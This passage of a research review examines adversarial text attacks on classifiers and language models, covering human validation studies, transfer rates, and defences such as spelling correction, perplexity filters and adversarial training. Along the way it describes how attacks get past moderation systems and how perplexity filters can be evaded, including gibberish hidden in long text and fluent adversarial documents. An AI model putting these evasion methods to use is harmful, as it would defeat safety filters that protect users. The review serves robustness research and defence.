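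Some of the earlier studies that seem small were larger than they look. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe Morris and colleagues' work as a ten-participant survey, but ten is the number of answers per text. Morris and colleagues collected 2,000 answers on whether a computer had altered the text, compared with about 3,500 in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. The results were also similar, with Morris and colleagues' raters suspecting 57.0% of TextFooler's texts and 18.6% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues' table of earlier research also lists three participants for HotFlip, although at least three workers labelled each of its 600 news items.

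### How much of the error comes from the edits?

Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasize that people put 28.14% of the altered texts in the wrong class, and they attribute this to the edits. But people also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals, so the increase due to alteration is

$$28.14 - 11.22 = 16.92 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The comparison is reasonably fair, because the originals were also reviews on which some attack had succeeded. If the answers are independent, the true increase is probably between 14 and 20 points. This precision is the main benefit of a large study. In HotFlip's smaller test, chance could have produced the whole difference.

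The increase of 17 points is not quite the same as the share of texts whose sentiment changed. When an edit reverses a review, readers who would have mislabelled the original may now give the official label by accident. Suppose edits reverse a share $f$ of the texts and readers misjudge 11.22% of all texts, reversed or not. The share of official labels is then

$$0.8878(1-f) + 0.1122f = 0.7186,$$

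which gives an $f$ of about 22%. If the damaged texts instead left readers guessing between the two labels, $f$ would be about 44%. The study can't distinguish between these cases because it offered no neutral option.

### Differences between the attacks

| Attack | Official label | Called computer-altered | Clarity (1 to 4) | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
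| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | none |

For IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler and FGA, the share of official labels was not significantly lower than for the original texts. For BAE and CLARE, it was only slightly better than guessing. The overall figure of 71.86% therefore depends heavily on which attacks the researchers included.

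BAE and CLARE show why studies need to ask about validity and naturalness separately. They preserved the label worst, yet only FGA's texts aroused less suspicion than theirs. BAE and CLARE use masked language models, which suggest words that fit the sentence, including antonyms. Kuleshov's labels were almost as good as the originals', but people suspected its texts 63.9% of the time.

People who knew how many words had changed found 52.38% of them. Marking words at random would have found about a quarter, because the attacks had changed so many words. When people didn't know the number, they found 45.28% of the changed words in the texts they suspected.

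English proficiency made a modest difference. Participants with limited English found 42.7% of the changed words when they didn't know how many there were, compared with 48.4% for native or bilingual speakers. So reading in a second language can explain only a little of why the students in Liang and colleagues' test missed nearly all the edits.

### Do grammar errors make people suspicious?

Dyrmishi and colleagues report, to their surprise, that people did not suspect a text more when they saw grammar errors in it. This is based on altered texts, which participants called computer-altered 44.6% of the time when they answered "yes" about grammar errors, 73.0% when they answered "no" and 63.6% when they answered "not sure".

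The claim holds only if "yes" means the text had errors. The wording of the question suggests that "yes" means the text follows grammar rules. On that reading, people suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found correct, which reverses the claim.

The overall suspicion rate fits either reading, but the answers about clarity favour the reversal. People suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear and only 25.5% of those they found very clear. It would be strange if unclear meaning raised suspicion and bad grammar lowered it. The confusion may have arisen from a later question that asked whether the edit introduced errors, where "yes" did mean errors. The researchers published the individual answers, so a recount could check for the reversal.

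### The effect of changing more words

Larger perturbations made people more suspicious and made the meaning less clear and less faithful to the original. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between perturbation size and either validity or the share of changed words that people identified. However, they pooled nine very different attacks, which could hide an effect within any one of them.

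The researchers wanted to spread the texts evenly over perturbation sizes up to 40%, but the ratings lean towards heavy edits. About 63% of the ratings of altered texts were for texts with more than a fifth of the words changed, and 27% were for texts with 35% to 40% changed. Few attacks would normally produce such a mixture, so the overall suspicion rate is probably somewhat too high. The excess may be small, though, because in Morris and colleagues' experiments TextFooler changed about 19% of the words on Rotten Tomatoes, and people suspected its texts almost as often as in the newer study.

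### What this says about gradient attacks

None of the nine attacks uses gradients. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out HotFlip because it was incompatible with the newer BERT-based models. They also excluded character edits, because people easily notice them and a spelling checker can often reverse them. They therefore did not directly measure how people respond to a gradient attack or to a headline containing "mooP". Character edits would probably arouse plenty of suspicion but preserve the label better, as they did in HotFlip's own test.

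The results are more informative about word-level gradient attacks that take their replacements from the same sources. TextGrad, like BAE, takes its replacements from a masked language model, and the two preserved the label about equally badly in Hou and colleagues' comparison. The list of possible replacements seems to affect validity more than the search method does, so BAE's 55.4% is a better guide to TextGrad than the average of all nine attacks.

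*Vision-fused Attack* (2024) included HotFlip in a test with 105 people, but the target was a machine translation system. The researchers told participants that the texts had been changed and asked whether the changes affected their understanding. Participants then compared only the texts they had picked at that stage with the originals. This procedure can miss an edit that changes a sentence's meaning but leaves it clear.

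### A larger study with milder results

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recruited 120 people to rate sentiment and another 120 to rate naturalness. They attacked a RoBERTa classifier with four algorithms that also appear in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The table shows how often people's judgements matched the official label.

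| Attack | IMDB reviews, Mozes and colleagues | Texts of up to 50 words, Dyrmishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 93% | 85.9% |
| FGA | 86% | 84.2% |
| BAE | 82% | 55.4% |
| PSO | 82% | 63.5% |

Mozes and colleagues averaged three or four ratings for each text and excluded texts whose average was exactly neutral, which must account for some of the difference. The attacks also changed a much smaller share of the words, an average of 4% to 8% in the examples that kept their sentiment.

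The unchanged text in a review also helps keep its original label correct. One reviewer was amazed that big stars would appear in "one of the dullest movies" ever. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which fooled the classifier, but people still gave the review the most negative rating possible.

The edits also reduced naturalness only slightly. Among successful examples that kept their sentiment, TextFooler lowered the average rating by 0.67 on a five-point scale, BAE by 0.20 and PSO by 0.17, while FGA's texts scored slightly higher than the originals. Across all the texts, naturalness fell as the share of changed words rose (correlation −0.31).

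Mozes and colleagues also had 43 people make adversarial examples by replacing words in reviews, with immediate feedback from the classifier. The participants fooled it on about half of the reviews, but only 58% of those successes kept their sentiment. Even people told to preserve the meaning found it hard to do so while changing the model's answer.

### Designing a fair test

A sound study also has people rate unaltered texts, preferably the originals of the altered ones. *VertAttack* (2024) did this for an attack that writes words vertically. Crowd workers correctly labelled 77% of 100 altered film reviews and 81% of the originals. Machine judges need a baseline too, since GPT-4o mislabelled 8.5% of the unaltered film reviews in *LBA*.

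Researchers also need to decide what to tell raters about the edits. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, 31 master's and PhD students saw two scientific papers and tried to identify the altered one. They then looked for the edited paragraph in a paper they knew had been altered.

| Attack | Type of edit | Chose the altered paper | Found the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | letters | 62% | 96% |
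| PuncAttack | punctuation | 88% | 69% |
| TextFooler | words | 63% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | words | 50% | 8% |

The misspellings from DeepWordBug were hard to notice in a long paper but easy to find when people looked for them. BERT-Attack did best on both tasks, although its 50% accuracy figure is based on very few people. In that comparison, 72% of the answers were "can't distinguish", so the accuracy must refer to the remaining 28%. The percentages are consistent with 29 answers per attack, which would mean that only eight people made a choice and four of them were right.

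An edit that readers don't notice can still change the meaning. In a published example, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". Few readers would notice anything wrong, but the edited paper makes a different claim. *Breaking the Reviewer* says BERT-Attack preserves meaning, but these two tasks tested only whether people noticed the edits.

Shared instructions make results easier to compare across attacks. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that gave every team the same classifiers and texts. According to CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, at least two annotators judged each pair of texts, and a third joined when they disagreed. The annotators found that texts produced by the attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to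 Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* seldom kept their meaning. Yet the attack's average automatic meaning score was 0.84 out of 1 on fact-checking texts aimed at RoBERTa, the kind that the annotators mostly saw.

For some tasks, people can't judge the label. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, had GPT-4-turbo rewrite invented stories to appear true. When the rewrites were aimed at human readers, people could no longer tell them from true stories. Asking people to label a story as true or invented would therefore reveal little about whether a rewrite had kept the story's content.

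Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, dealt with this by comparing each statement with a short summary of the original story. They registered their study and analysis plan in advance. People and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrote statements to fool a lie detector based on ModernBERT, a newer BERT-type encoder. A separate group of 349 raters then gave 3,490 ratings of how realistically the original and rewritten statements followed from the summaries. The analysis accounted for some raters being stricter than others.

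On a scale from 1 to 5, the original statements averaged 3.56, the language model's rewrites 3.66 and the human rewrites 3.15. The difference between the originals and the model's rewrites was not statistically significant. Even the originals would have failed a fixed pass mark of 4, like the one Morris and colleagues used for a different question.

Pfründer and colleagues then removed the lowest-rated human rewrites, 70 in all (about 24%), until there was no longer strong evidence that the rest scored below the originals. They kept all of the model's rewrites because their average was already as high as the originals'. But a set with a good average can still include rewrites that changed the story. A summary of about three sentences also leaves out many details, which a rewrite could change without affecting its rating.

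## Do character-level or word-level examples transfer better?

An attacker who can't see the target model's parameters has to make the adversarial text on another model, the source, and hope that it also fools the target. Researchers usually report a transfer rate, which is the share of texts that fool the target out of those that fooled the source.

A "character-level example" can mean a text with changed characters or a text generated by attacking a model that takes characters as input. HotFlip's main experiment combined the two. The kind of edit determines what people see, and the target model's input unit determines how the edit is represented in the model's input. Most published experiments vary only one of these two factors.

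### What a misspelling becomes in another model

HotFlip's character edits always produce strings outside the vocabulary, so a word-level target with the same vocabulary maps them all to UNK. "MooP", "moxd" and "qood" would all become the same input, so only the gradient's choice of which word to edit transfers, and its choice of letter makes no difference.

Turning a word into UNK is much like deleting it, which removes evidence for the correct label but adds little for a wrong one. Suppose a word-level classifier adds up the scores of the words in a review and labels it positive if the total is above zero. A review contains "good" (+2), "charming" (+1.5) and "dull" (−1), for a total of 2.5. If UNK scores zero, misspelling "good" so that it becomes UNK leaves a total of 0.5, and the review stays positive. Replacing "good" with a word that scores −1 gives −0.5 and changes the label.

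UNK has its own embedding, which can push the classifier towards a particular label. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, for example, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tried eight replacements for "Storage" in the headline "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings". (This is a different team from the one behind T-PGD.) In each word-level model they examined, five of the replacements, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", had exactly the same effect, which suggests that the model mapped all five to UNK.

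In the most sensitive of these models, the five replacements lowered the log probability of the correct label by 4.14, dividing the probability by about 63. "Depot", which was apparently in the vocabulary, lowered the log probability by 6.38, dividing the probability by about 590. In the character-level models, the five rare words had different effects, none larger than 0.25.

A rare synonym can affect a word-level model in the same way as a misspelling. If the synonym is missing from the vocabularies of both the source and target models, some of the apparent transfer of word edits comes from both models treating it as an unknown word.

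Subword models rarely need UNK. In Liu and colleagues' example, BERT reads "boston" as a single token and "bosfon" as "bo", "sf" and "on". Another model may split the misspelling differently, but this may not matter much. After their attack on BERT, the tokenizer split 31.2% of the altered words differently from how the attack had intended, but only about 3% of attacks failed as a result. That test used the model under attack, so it is only indirect evidence about transfer.

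### Synonym swaps across 63 models

Yuan and colleagues trained 63 classifiers. Three were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The others included convolutional networks and LSTMs of various depths that read words, characters or both. For each source model, they attacked 1,000 texts, chose 500 successful examples at random and tested them on the other models.

The study used two attacks, the greedy PWWS and a genetic search. Both replace words with WordNet synonyms of the same part of speech, and neither uses gradients. Because both attacks edit only words, the study shows how word edits transfer between different kinds of model, but not whether character edits transfer better.

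Some target models are easier to fool than others, whichever source model the examples come from. To allow for this, the researchers trained two copies of each model from different random starting values and used the transfer rate between the copies as a baseline. They then changed one feature of the source model at a time and measured how far the transfer rate moved from the baseline.

How the model splits its input affected transfer most. For PWWS on AG News, changing it moved the transfer rate by 28.6 percentage points, compared with 19.7 for the type of network, 8.5 for the word embeddings and 6.6 for the depth. The four factors ranked the same on film reviews and for the genetic attack, but the genetic attack's differences on AG News were only 1.3 to 3.0 points, so the ranking matters much more for PWWS.

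The table gives PWWS's transfer rates on AG News, averaged over the four types of word embedding.

| Source | Word-level target | Character-level target | BERT-type target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 46% | 22% | 17% |
| Character-level | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| BERT-type | 34% | 33% | 40% |

Transfer rates between word-level models ranged from 39% to 50%. Rates between word-level and character-level models were lower in both directions, at 21% to 26%.

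Yuan and colleagues conclude that examples made on character-level models transfer much worse than others. This seems to result mostly from how they averaged. Four of their seven groups of targets are word-level, which favours word-level sources. If the three columns in the table count equally, word-level sources average 28% and character-level sources 27%.

Examples made on BERT-type models transferred best to other kinds of model, even though BERT-type models were the hardest to fool with examples made elsewhere. One reason may be that the texts successfully attacked on BERT are easy to attack on any model, since PWWS succeeded on only 33% of AG News texts against BERT, compared with 64% against an LSTM.

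Models trained on the same data also learn many of the same associations between words and labels. Yuan and colleagues used six of their models to derive replacement rules, such as "President" to "Chairman", that anyone can apply without querying the target. With up to 30% of the words changed, these rules fooled the 63 models on 69% of AG News texts on average. Rules based only on how often each word occurs with each label in the training data succeeded on 40%.

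One news item that fooled all 63 models mentions "Nortel Web Corp." instead of Nortel Networks, so it is still clearly about a technology company but names the wrong one. Another contains "Chairman Bush". These edits transfer well, but many readers would notice them.

### Typos and synonyms from the same gradient search

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest comparison of character and word edits. The attack adds noise to the embeddings and uses the gradient to adjust it, aiming to fool the classifier while keeping the noise small. It then rounds each noisy vector to the nearest entry in a list of permitted replacements for that word. The list can contain typos, WordNet synonyms or words with similar BERT embeddings in the same context, so the kind of edit can change while the search method stays the same.

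The researchers made adversarial examples by attacking a BERT classifier for SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, then tested them on models that the attack had never queried. The results below are for the largest of these models, a version of DeBERTa. The last column is the product of the two rates.

| Permitted edits | Fooled BERT | Transferred to DeBERTa | Fooled both |
|---|---|---|---|
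| Typos | 21.2% | 90.5% | 19% |
| WordNet synonyms | 53.8% | 86.8% | 47% |
| Contextually similar words | 90.2% | 80.6% | 73% |

Typos had the highest transfer rate, also for the two other targets. But typos fooled BERT on only about a fifth of the texts, presumably the easiest ones, while contextually similar words also succeeded on many harder texts. An attacker starting with 100 texts would fool both models on about 19 with typos and 73 with contextually similar words.

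The last column assumes that the transfer rate counts only examples that had already fooled BERT. Wang and colleagues don't state this clearly, but otherwise typos would have fooled an unseen model four times as often as the model they were made for. The shares of changed words also suggest that the transferred examples came from a stricter version of the attack, which succeeds only if the model predicts one particular wrong label. Typos succeeded on only 10.2% of texts in that version and contextually similar words on 69.7%, which would make the selection problem even worse.

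The transfer rates are also suspiciously high, since no cross-model rate in the 63-model table exceeds 34%. One explanation is that some edits changed the correct label and DeBERTa predicted the new one. The human check in *SemAttack* covered Yelp reviews and Chinese news, but not the SNLI texts.

A second experiment, on Chinese news, is fairer in one respect, because neither group of examples was limited to the easy texts. The typos replaced a character with one that looks or sounds similar. In direct attacks on BERT, typos succeeded on 96.6% of texts and contextually similar words on 95.0%. When the attacker trained a substitute on the target's outputs and attacked the substitute, the rates were 52.3% for typos and 55.9% for contextually similar words. On a set of Chinese financial texts, they were 49.4% and 51.8%.

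These small differences suggest that the kind of edit may not matter much when the attacks are about equally strong. However, unlike "mooP", a Chinese typo is still a real character that appeared in the model's training data, so the result may not apply to English misspellings.

English character edits can transfer. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate HotFlip's choices of letters and used it to attack Perspective, Google's commercial toxicity classifier. The attack changed Perspective's prediction for 42% of toxic texts, while people could still easily tell that the texts were toxic. In the tests that counted edits, the imitating networks needed an average of five to nine letter changes to alter a prediction, compared with 56 for random changes. Imitating HotFlip's gradient-based choices therefore helped, but the experiment included no word edits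 for comparison.

### Does a readable text transfer worse?

Xu and colleagues tested BERT on examples that three attacks had made against convolutional and LSTM classifiers. TextFooler's examples, which had the best overall quality, fooled BERT least. HotFlip's examples also transferred poorly. The attack by Tsai and colleagues transferred best, although its texts were less fluent and kept less of the original meaning.

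The apparent conflict between readability and transfer may come from when the attack stops. Xu and colleagues read TextFooler's examples and found that it changed as few words as possible and stopped as soon as the label changed. The source classifier often gave the two labels nearly equal scores. Such a text is only just past that model's decision boundary, so it may not fool another model whose boundary is slightly further away.

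Let $m$ be the wrong label's lead over the correct one on the source, and let the lead on the target be $m + d$, where $d$ varies from text to text. Suppose $d$ is normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. An example with $m = 0$ then fools the target 31% of the time, while one with $m = 3$ does so 84% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a few extra edits after the label changes could greatly improve transfer by raising $m$.

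GBDA continues its search until the wrong label leads by a set margin. Examples that Guo and colleagues made on GPT-2 reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 8.8%. The attack could draw up to 1,000 texts for each news item and try them on BERT until one worked, so the result can't be compared with a transfer rate from a single attempt. If each text had only a 0.3% chance of fooling BERT, at least one of 1,000 independent tries would succeed 95% of the time.

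Successful attacks needed far fewer tries than the 1,000 allowed. The average was 107 per news item, and BERT still classified 8.8% of items correctly. If each of those items used all 1,000 tries, the others needed only about 20 each. The same distribution of texts also reduced ALBERT's accuracy to 7.5% and RoBERTa's to 10.7%.

This came with lower similarity to the originals. Average similarity was 0.90 for texts that fooled GPT-2 directly, but only 0.69 for those aimed at BERT. Guo and colleagues also varied the weight of the similarity penalty between 10 and 50. With a lower weight, the attack could change the texts more and needed fewer tries to reduce the target's accuracy to a given level.

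This shows that similarity conflicts with transfer, but similarity is not quite the same as readability. Hou and colleagues provide a better test of fluency. They exchanged examples among BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT classifiers trained on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences. The table shows averages over the three models and all six pairings, except for perplexity, which comes from the attacks on BERT.

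| Attack | Success on the attacked model | Success on another model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 74% | 29% | 431 |
| BERT-Attack | 83% | 38% | 411 |
| Greedy search | 89% | 54% | 428 |
| BAE-R | 86% | 56% | 287 |
| TextGrad | 94% | 57% | 266 |

The two attacks with the most fluent text transferred best, so fluency doesn't seem to prevent transfer. It doesn't seem to help much either, since the greedy search takes its replacements from the same lists as TextGrad and transferred almost as well despite much higher perplexity.

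Hou and colleagues report that TextGrad transfers better than the other attacks in nearly all cases, which is true for most of those attacks but not for BAE-R. BAE-R did slightly better than TextGrad in five of the six pairings, and TextGrad's average is higher only because of one strong result.

BAE-R and TextGrad are also the two attacks for which annotators gave fewer than half of the sentences their original label. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants gave the official label most often to TextFooler's texts, less often to BERT-Attack's and least often to BAE's, the reverse of the attacks' order for transfer. That study used different texts and a different target model, and three attacks are too few to establish a rule. Still, we would expect this pattern if many of the transferred examples had changed in meaning.

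By a rough calculation, this effect could account for most of TextGrad's apparent transfer. About 60% of its successes also fooled another model. Suppose that, out of 100 successes, 57 have a new correct label, in line with the annotators' answers, and the second model recognizes the new meaning in 90% of these. That would produce about 51 apparent transfers. The other nine of the 60 would come from the 43 valid examples, a genuine transfer rate of about one in five.

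Preserving meaning seems to conflict with a high reported transfer rate more than readability does, partly because the scoring counts some examples as successful even though the edit changed their correct label. Misspellings usually don't change the correct label, so their rates should be less inflated.

Making a text unreadable doesn't guarantee that it will transfer. When Li and colleagues used HotFlip to write passages that a search engine would rank highly, most of the passages had a transfer success rate of 0.0% on other search models. They suspect that the attack relies too heavily on the source model's gradient. A passage also had to reach the top 20 results to count as a success, which is probably harder than changing which of a few labels a classifier picks.

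The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* mentions a similar pattern, in which examples made with a single gradient step transfer better than those made with repeated steps but are weaker against the source model. This can't be a general rule for text, because Tsai and colleagues' attack takes repeated steps and transferred best of the three attacks Xu and colleagues tried.

### An experiment that would compare them directly

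A direct test would train three source classifiers on the same texts, split into characters for one, words for another and subwords for the third. The researchers would attack each classifier with the same gradient search, once with only misspellings allowed and once with only word replacements. Both searches would continue until the wrong label led by the same margin, so that neither set of examples ended closer to the decision boundary.

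The targets would be new classifiers of all three kinds, trained from different random starting values, and a large language model used as a classifier. Each altered text would be tried only once on each target.

For subword models, Liu and colleagues' misspellings and GBDA's token replacements would be a good starting point. When Liu and colleagues used both to attack BERT directly, the two lowered its accuracy on AG News almost equally, but GBDA's texts averaged 76.3 single-character edits from the originals, more than four times as many as the misspelled texts.

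The comparison should include only texts on which both character-level and word-level edits fooled the source model, which would remove the advantage that typos had in *SemAttack*. People would then label every altered text, and the researchers would exclude any whose label had changed. With about 330 texts left for each kind of edit, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between transfer rates of 25% and 35%.

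Researchers could test where the effect of a misspelling comes from by making two more versions of each text, one with the misspelled words deleted and one with the same words misspelled at random. If random misspellings fool the target just as often, the gradient has contributed only the choice of words. If deletion does too, the effect comes from losing the original words, whatever letters replace them.

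## When does it matter whether a person can read the altered text?

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker needs to hide the edits. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that spam, phishing and fake news have to get past a filter and then still have the intended effect on a reader. A phishing email in awkward English makes people suspicious, and hate speech that nobody recognizes as hateful does no harm. They conclude that invalid or unnatural examples are not relevant threats.

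In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) draw a different conclusion from the same situation. In their view, an attacker wants to get past the detector and convey the harmful meaning. Someone who posts an insult doesn't mind if everyone notices the odd spelling, as long as the target understands the insult. They therefore consider fooling the detector, keeping the meaning and using few queries more important than making small edits and writing good English.

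The two positions are fairly close, because both require validity. They differ over naturalness, but Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent, and would sacrifice fluency only when it conflicts with the attacker's main aims. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the use. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether readers have to believe the message or only understand it.

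### A message meant for people

Chen and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers on ten datasets of spam, toxic comments, misinformation and other security problems, with access only to the classifiers' decisions. They compared published attacks with ROCKET, their own attack built from simple rules, such as misspelling words and adding irrelevant ones. People then judged whether the altered texts had kept their harmful meaning. The table shows success rates on a set of hateful and offensive tweets, and the ratings for toxic text.

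| Attack | Edits | Success rate | Meaning kept (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | words | 10.4% | 0.87 |
| PWWS | words | 9.9% | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | words | 56.8% | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, lighter setting | characters | 56.4% | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, heavier setting | characters | 85.4% | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | mixed | 72.4% | 1.98 |

This is good evidence that, for insults, visible edits serve the attacker better than word replacements. It is much weaker evidence about spam, where naturalness matters more. No attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of the emails in either spam dataset, and in one of them the best attack succeeded on 2.2%.

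Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, found an even wider gap between people and machines when they tested harmful messages with conspicuous changes to layout and typography, made without gradients. People recognized the harmful content more than 86% of the time, while 13 moderation systems detected less than 1% of it. But the main result does not measure whether people would be persuaded by a false claim, which is harder than recognizing a threat or a slur.

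Attackers who need to persuade people may now be able to produce fluent text that also fools the target model. Pfründer and colleagues used a language model to rewrite statements to fool a lie detector, and raters found the rewrites as realistic as the originals. Word-level gradient attacks have not produced comparable results.

### An input that only a machine reads

Some altered texts never reach a human reader. For example, a retrieval system may pass a document to a language model and show the user only the model's answer. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that the strings gradient searches find against language models are often unreadable to people. Such strings can still work on the model.

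If the goal is to test whether a system responds as it should, an adversarial text doesn't have to be readable or natural unless a filter or an auditor checks it. For example, a search engine that ranks gibberish first has made a mistake even if nobody can understand the text. The text may also have no original label to preserve.

Dyrmishi and colleagues exempt attacks from human evaluation only if the target system doesn't involve or affect people. That exemption seems too narrow, because a bad answer affects the user who receives it even if that user never sees the altered text. A better test is whether anyone reads the altered text. Automated peer review, the subject of *Breaking the Reviewer*, is a borderline case because a language model writes the review but an editor may still read the paper.

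### A test of what a model has learned

Researchers also alter texts to find out what a classifier relies on. Validity matters most for this use, because without it they can't tell a mistake from a correct response to a new meaning. Naturalness matters only for some conclusions. The errors should resemble real ones if researchers want to predict how a classifier will handle customers' typing errors, but "mooP" is enough to show that one letter can outweigh the rest of a headline.

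Gradient attacks are well suited to researchers examining their own model. Chen and colleagues consider access to gradients a reasonable assumption in that case, but an unrealistic one for someone trying to get past a moderation system.

Invalid examples remain a problem in such tests, and *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* lists them among the faults of current robustness evaluation. In *LBA*, GPT-4o rated how well five word-level attacks on short film reviews preserved meaning, and the scores ranged from 61% to 66%. If these scores are roughly right, about a third of the classifier's apparent errors are doubtful, and the classifier looks less robust than it is.

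### Correcting the spelling

Poor readability can help a defender, since a misspelling shows where the text may have changed. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) ran successful adversarial examples through LanguageTool. Its corrections eliminated 87.4% of DeepWordBug's examples, but only 7.31% of TextFooler's. The program can repair "pKorly executed comedy", but "faintly executed comedy" contains no spelling or grammar error for it to correct.

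These figures come from attacks that did not account for the correction. An attacker who can run the same correction program could keep only the edits it leaves unchanged. Correction can also damage unaltered text by changing unusual names or slang.

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) trains a model to rewrite the text without the attacker's edits. This could also undo some word replacements. But if an attack has changed "good" to "bad" and the sentence still makes sense, the text may contain no sign of the change for the model to detect.

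Defences built for synonym replacement may not stop misspellings. When Chen and colleagues tested a leading defence, DeepWordBug and ROCKET consistently did better against it than the word-level attacks.

### Filtering out improbable text

A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability, and it works best against gibberish. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) tested documents designed to stop a retrieval system from answering questions. Their average perplexity was 290.64, compared with 15.93 for ordinary documents, so a filter could separate most of them from ordinary text.

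A long, ordinary text can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose 90 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and another ten have a perplexity of 10,000. The perplexity of the whole text is

$$\exp(0.9 \ln 20 + 0.1 \ln 10{,}000) \approx 37,$$

which might well pass. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore also tests a filter that checks the text in short windows. Attacks that included a penalty for high perplexity almost always passed the simple filter, but they passed the windowed one less reliably. The price of this protection was high, at about one in ten harmless user requests.

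*Lessons from Defending Gemini* found that a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text and poorly against one that produced readable text. The report also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may trigger false alarms, since legitimate text can be improbable too.

Filtering discards more of the original text when attackers adapt. *Humpty Dumpty* (2020) studied sentences planted in the text from which a program learns word embeddings. To remove 80% of the planted sentences, a filter had to discard 20% of the original text. When the attacker wrote the sentences to evade detection, the filter had to discard 50% to 70%.

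Fluent attacks can be more predictable than honest text. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), adversarial documents for one question-answering dataset had an average perplexity of 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1), while honest documents averaged 29.0 (standard deviation 101.1). The perplexity filter had an AUC of 0.548, meaning it would correctly rank a random pair of one adversarial and one honest document 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a set of financial questions, a filter for high perplexity missed every attack, and a filter for low perplexity would have rejected some of the most reliable documents.

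In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026), a filter set to reject 1% of real user prompts caught all the random strings but missed a third of the more natural ones. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter with that 1% false-alarm rate rejects about ten legitimate prompts for each attack, even if it catches every attack.

These filters were mostly tested on prompts and documents for language models. They may be worse at catching misspelled messages sent to a classifier. ROCKET's texts contained more grammatical errors than those of the other attacks, but a language model scored them as more fluent. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because language models are trained on so much informal writing.

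### Training on altered text

Adversarial training adds altered texts to a classifier's training data, with the labels of the originals. Zhang and colleagues accept obvious errors in adversarial text only for this purpose. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on AG News with HotFlip's character edits and compared the result with using random character edits and with adding gradient noise to the character embeddings, following Miyato and colleagues.

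| Training | Error on unaltered items | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random edits | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip edits | 7.65% | 69.32% |

If the success rates count only items that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, its accuracy under attack rose from about 2% to 28%. The gradient clearly helped, since random edits hardly helped at all. The improvement on unaltered items is less certain, because it amounts to about 47 of the 7,600 test items and another training run might give a different figure.

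HotFlip still succeeded more than two thirds of the time after adversarial training because the test attack was stronger than the training attack. The test attack used beam search. To save time in training, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead computed one gradient for each text and made all the best replacements at once.

The training texts must have been hard to read. The researchers replaced 20% of the characters, and if those replacements fell at random, about two thirds of five-letter words would contain an error. Training on these texts still improved the classifier, so training examples don't have to be easy to read.

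Altered texts used to train a classifier need correct labels. If an edit turns "the movie is great" into "the movie is awful" and the text keeps its positive label, the classifier learns that "awful" is praise. Annotators gave TextGrad's examples their original label less than half the time, so with examples like these, much of the added data could teach the classifier similar errors.

In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu and colleagues train a text generator together with a more robust classifier, and try to keep the generator from reversing a review's sentiment. They train the generator to make the classifier give a less confident wrong answer, such as 60% positive instead of 100%, which should make reversals less likely. They also use word embeddings adjusted to keep opposites apart, and they copy most words directly from the original. Across the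 successive versions they checked, the share of texts that kept their sentiment rose from 12% to 68%. Most of the failures were unclear rather than reversed. Xu and colleagues report that the resulting classifier withstands attacks better than one trained by adding adversarial examples to the data.

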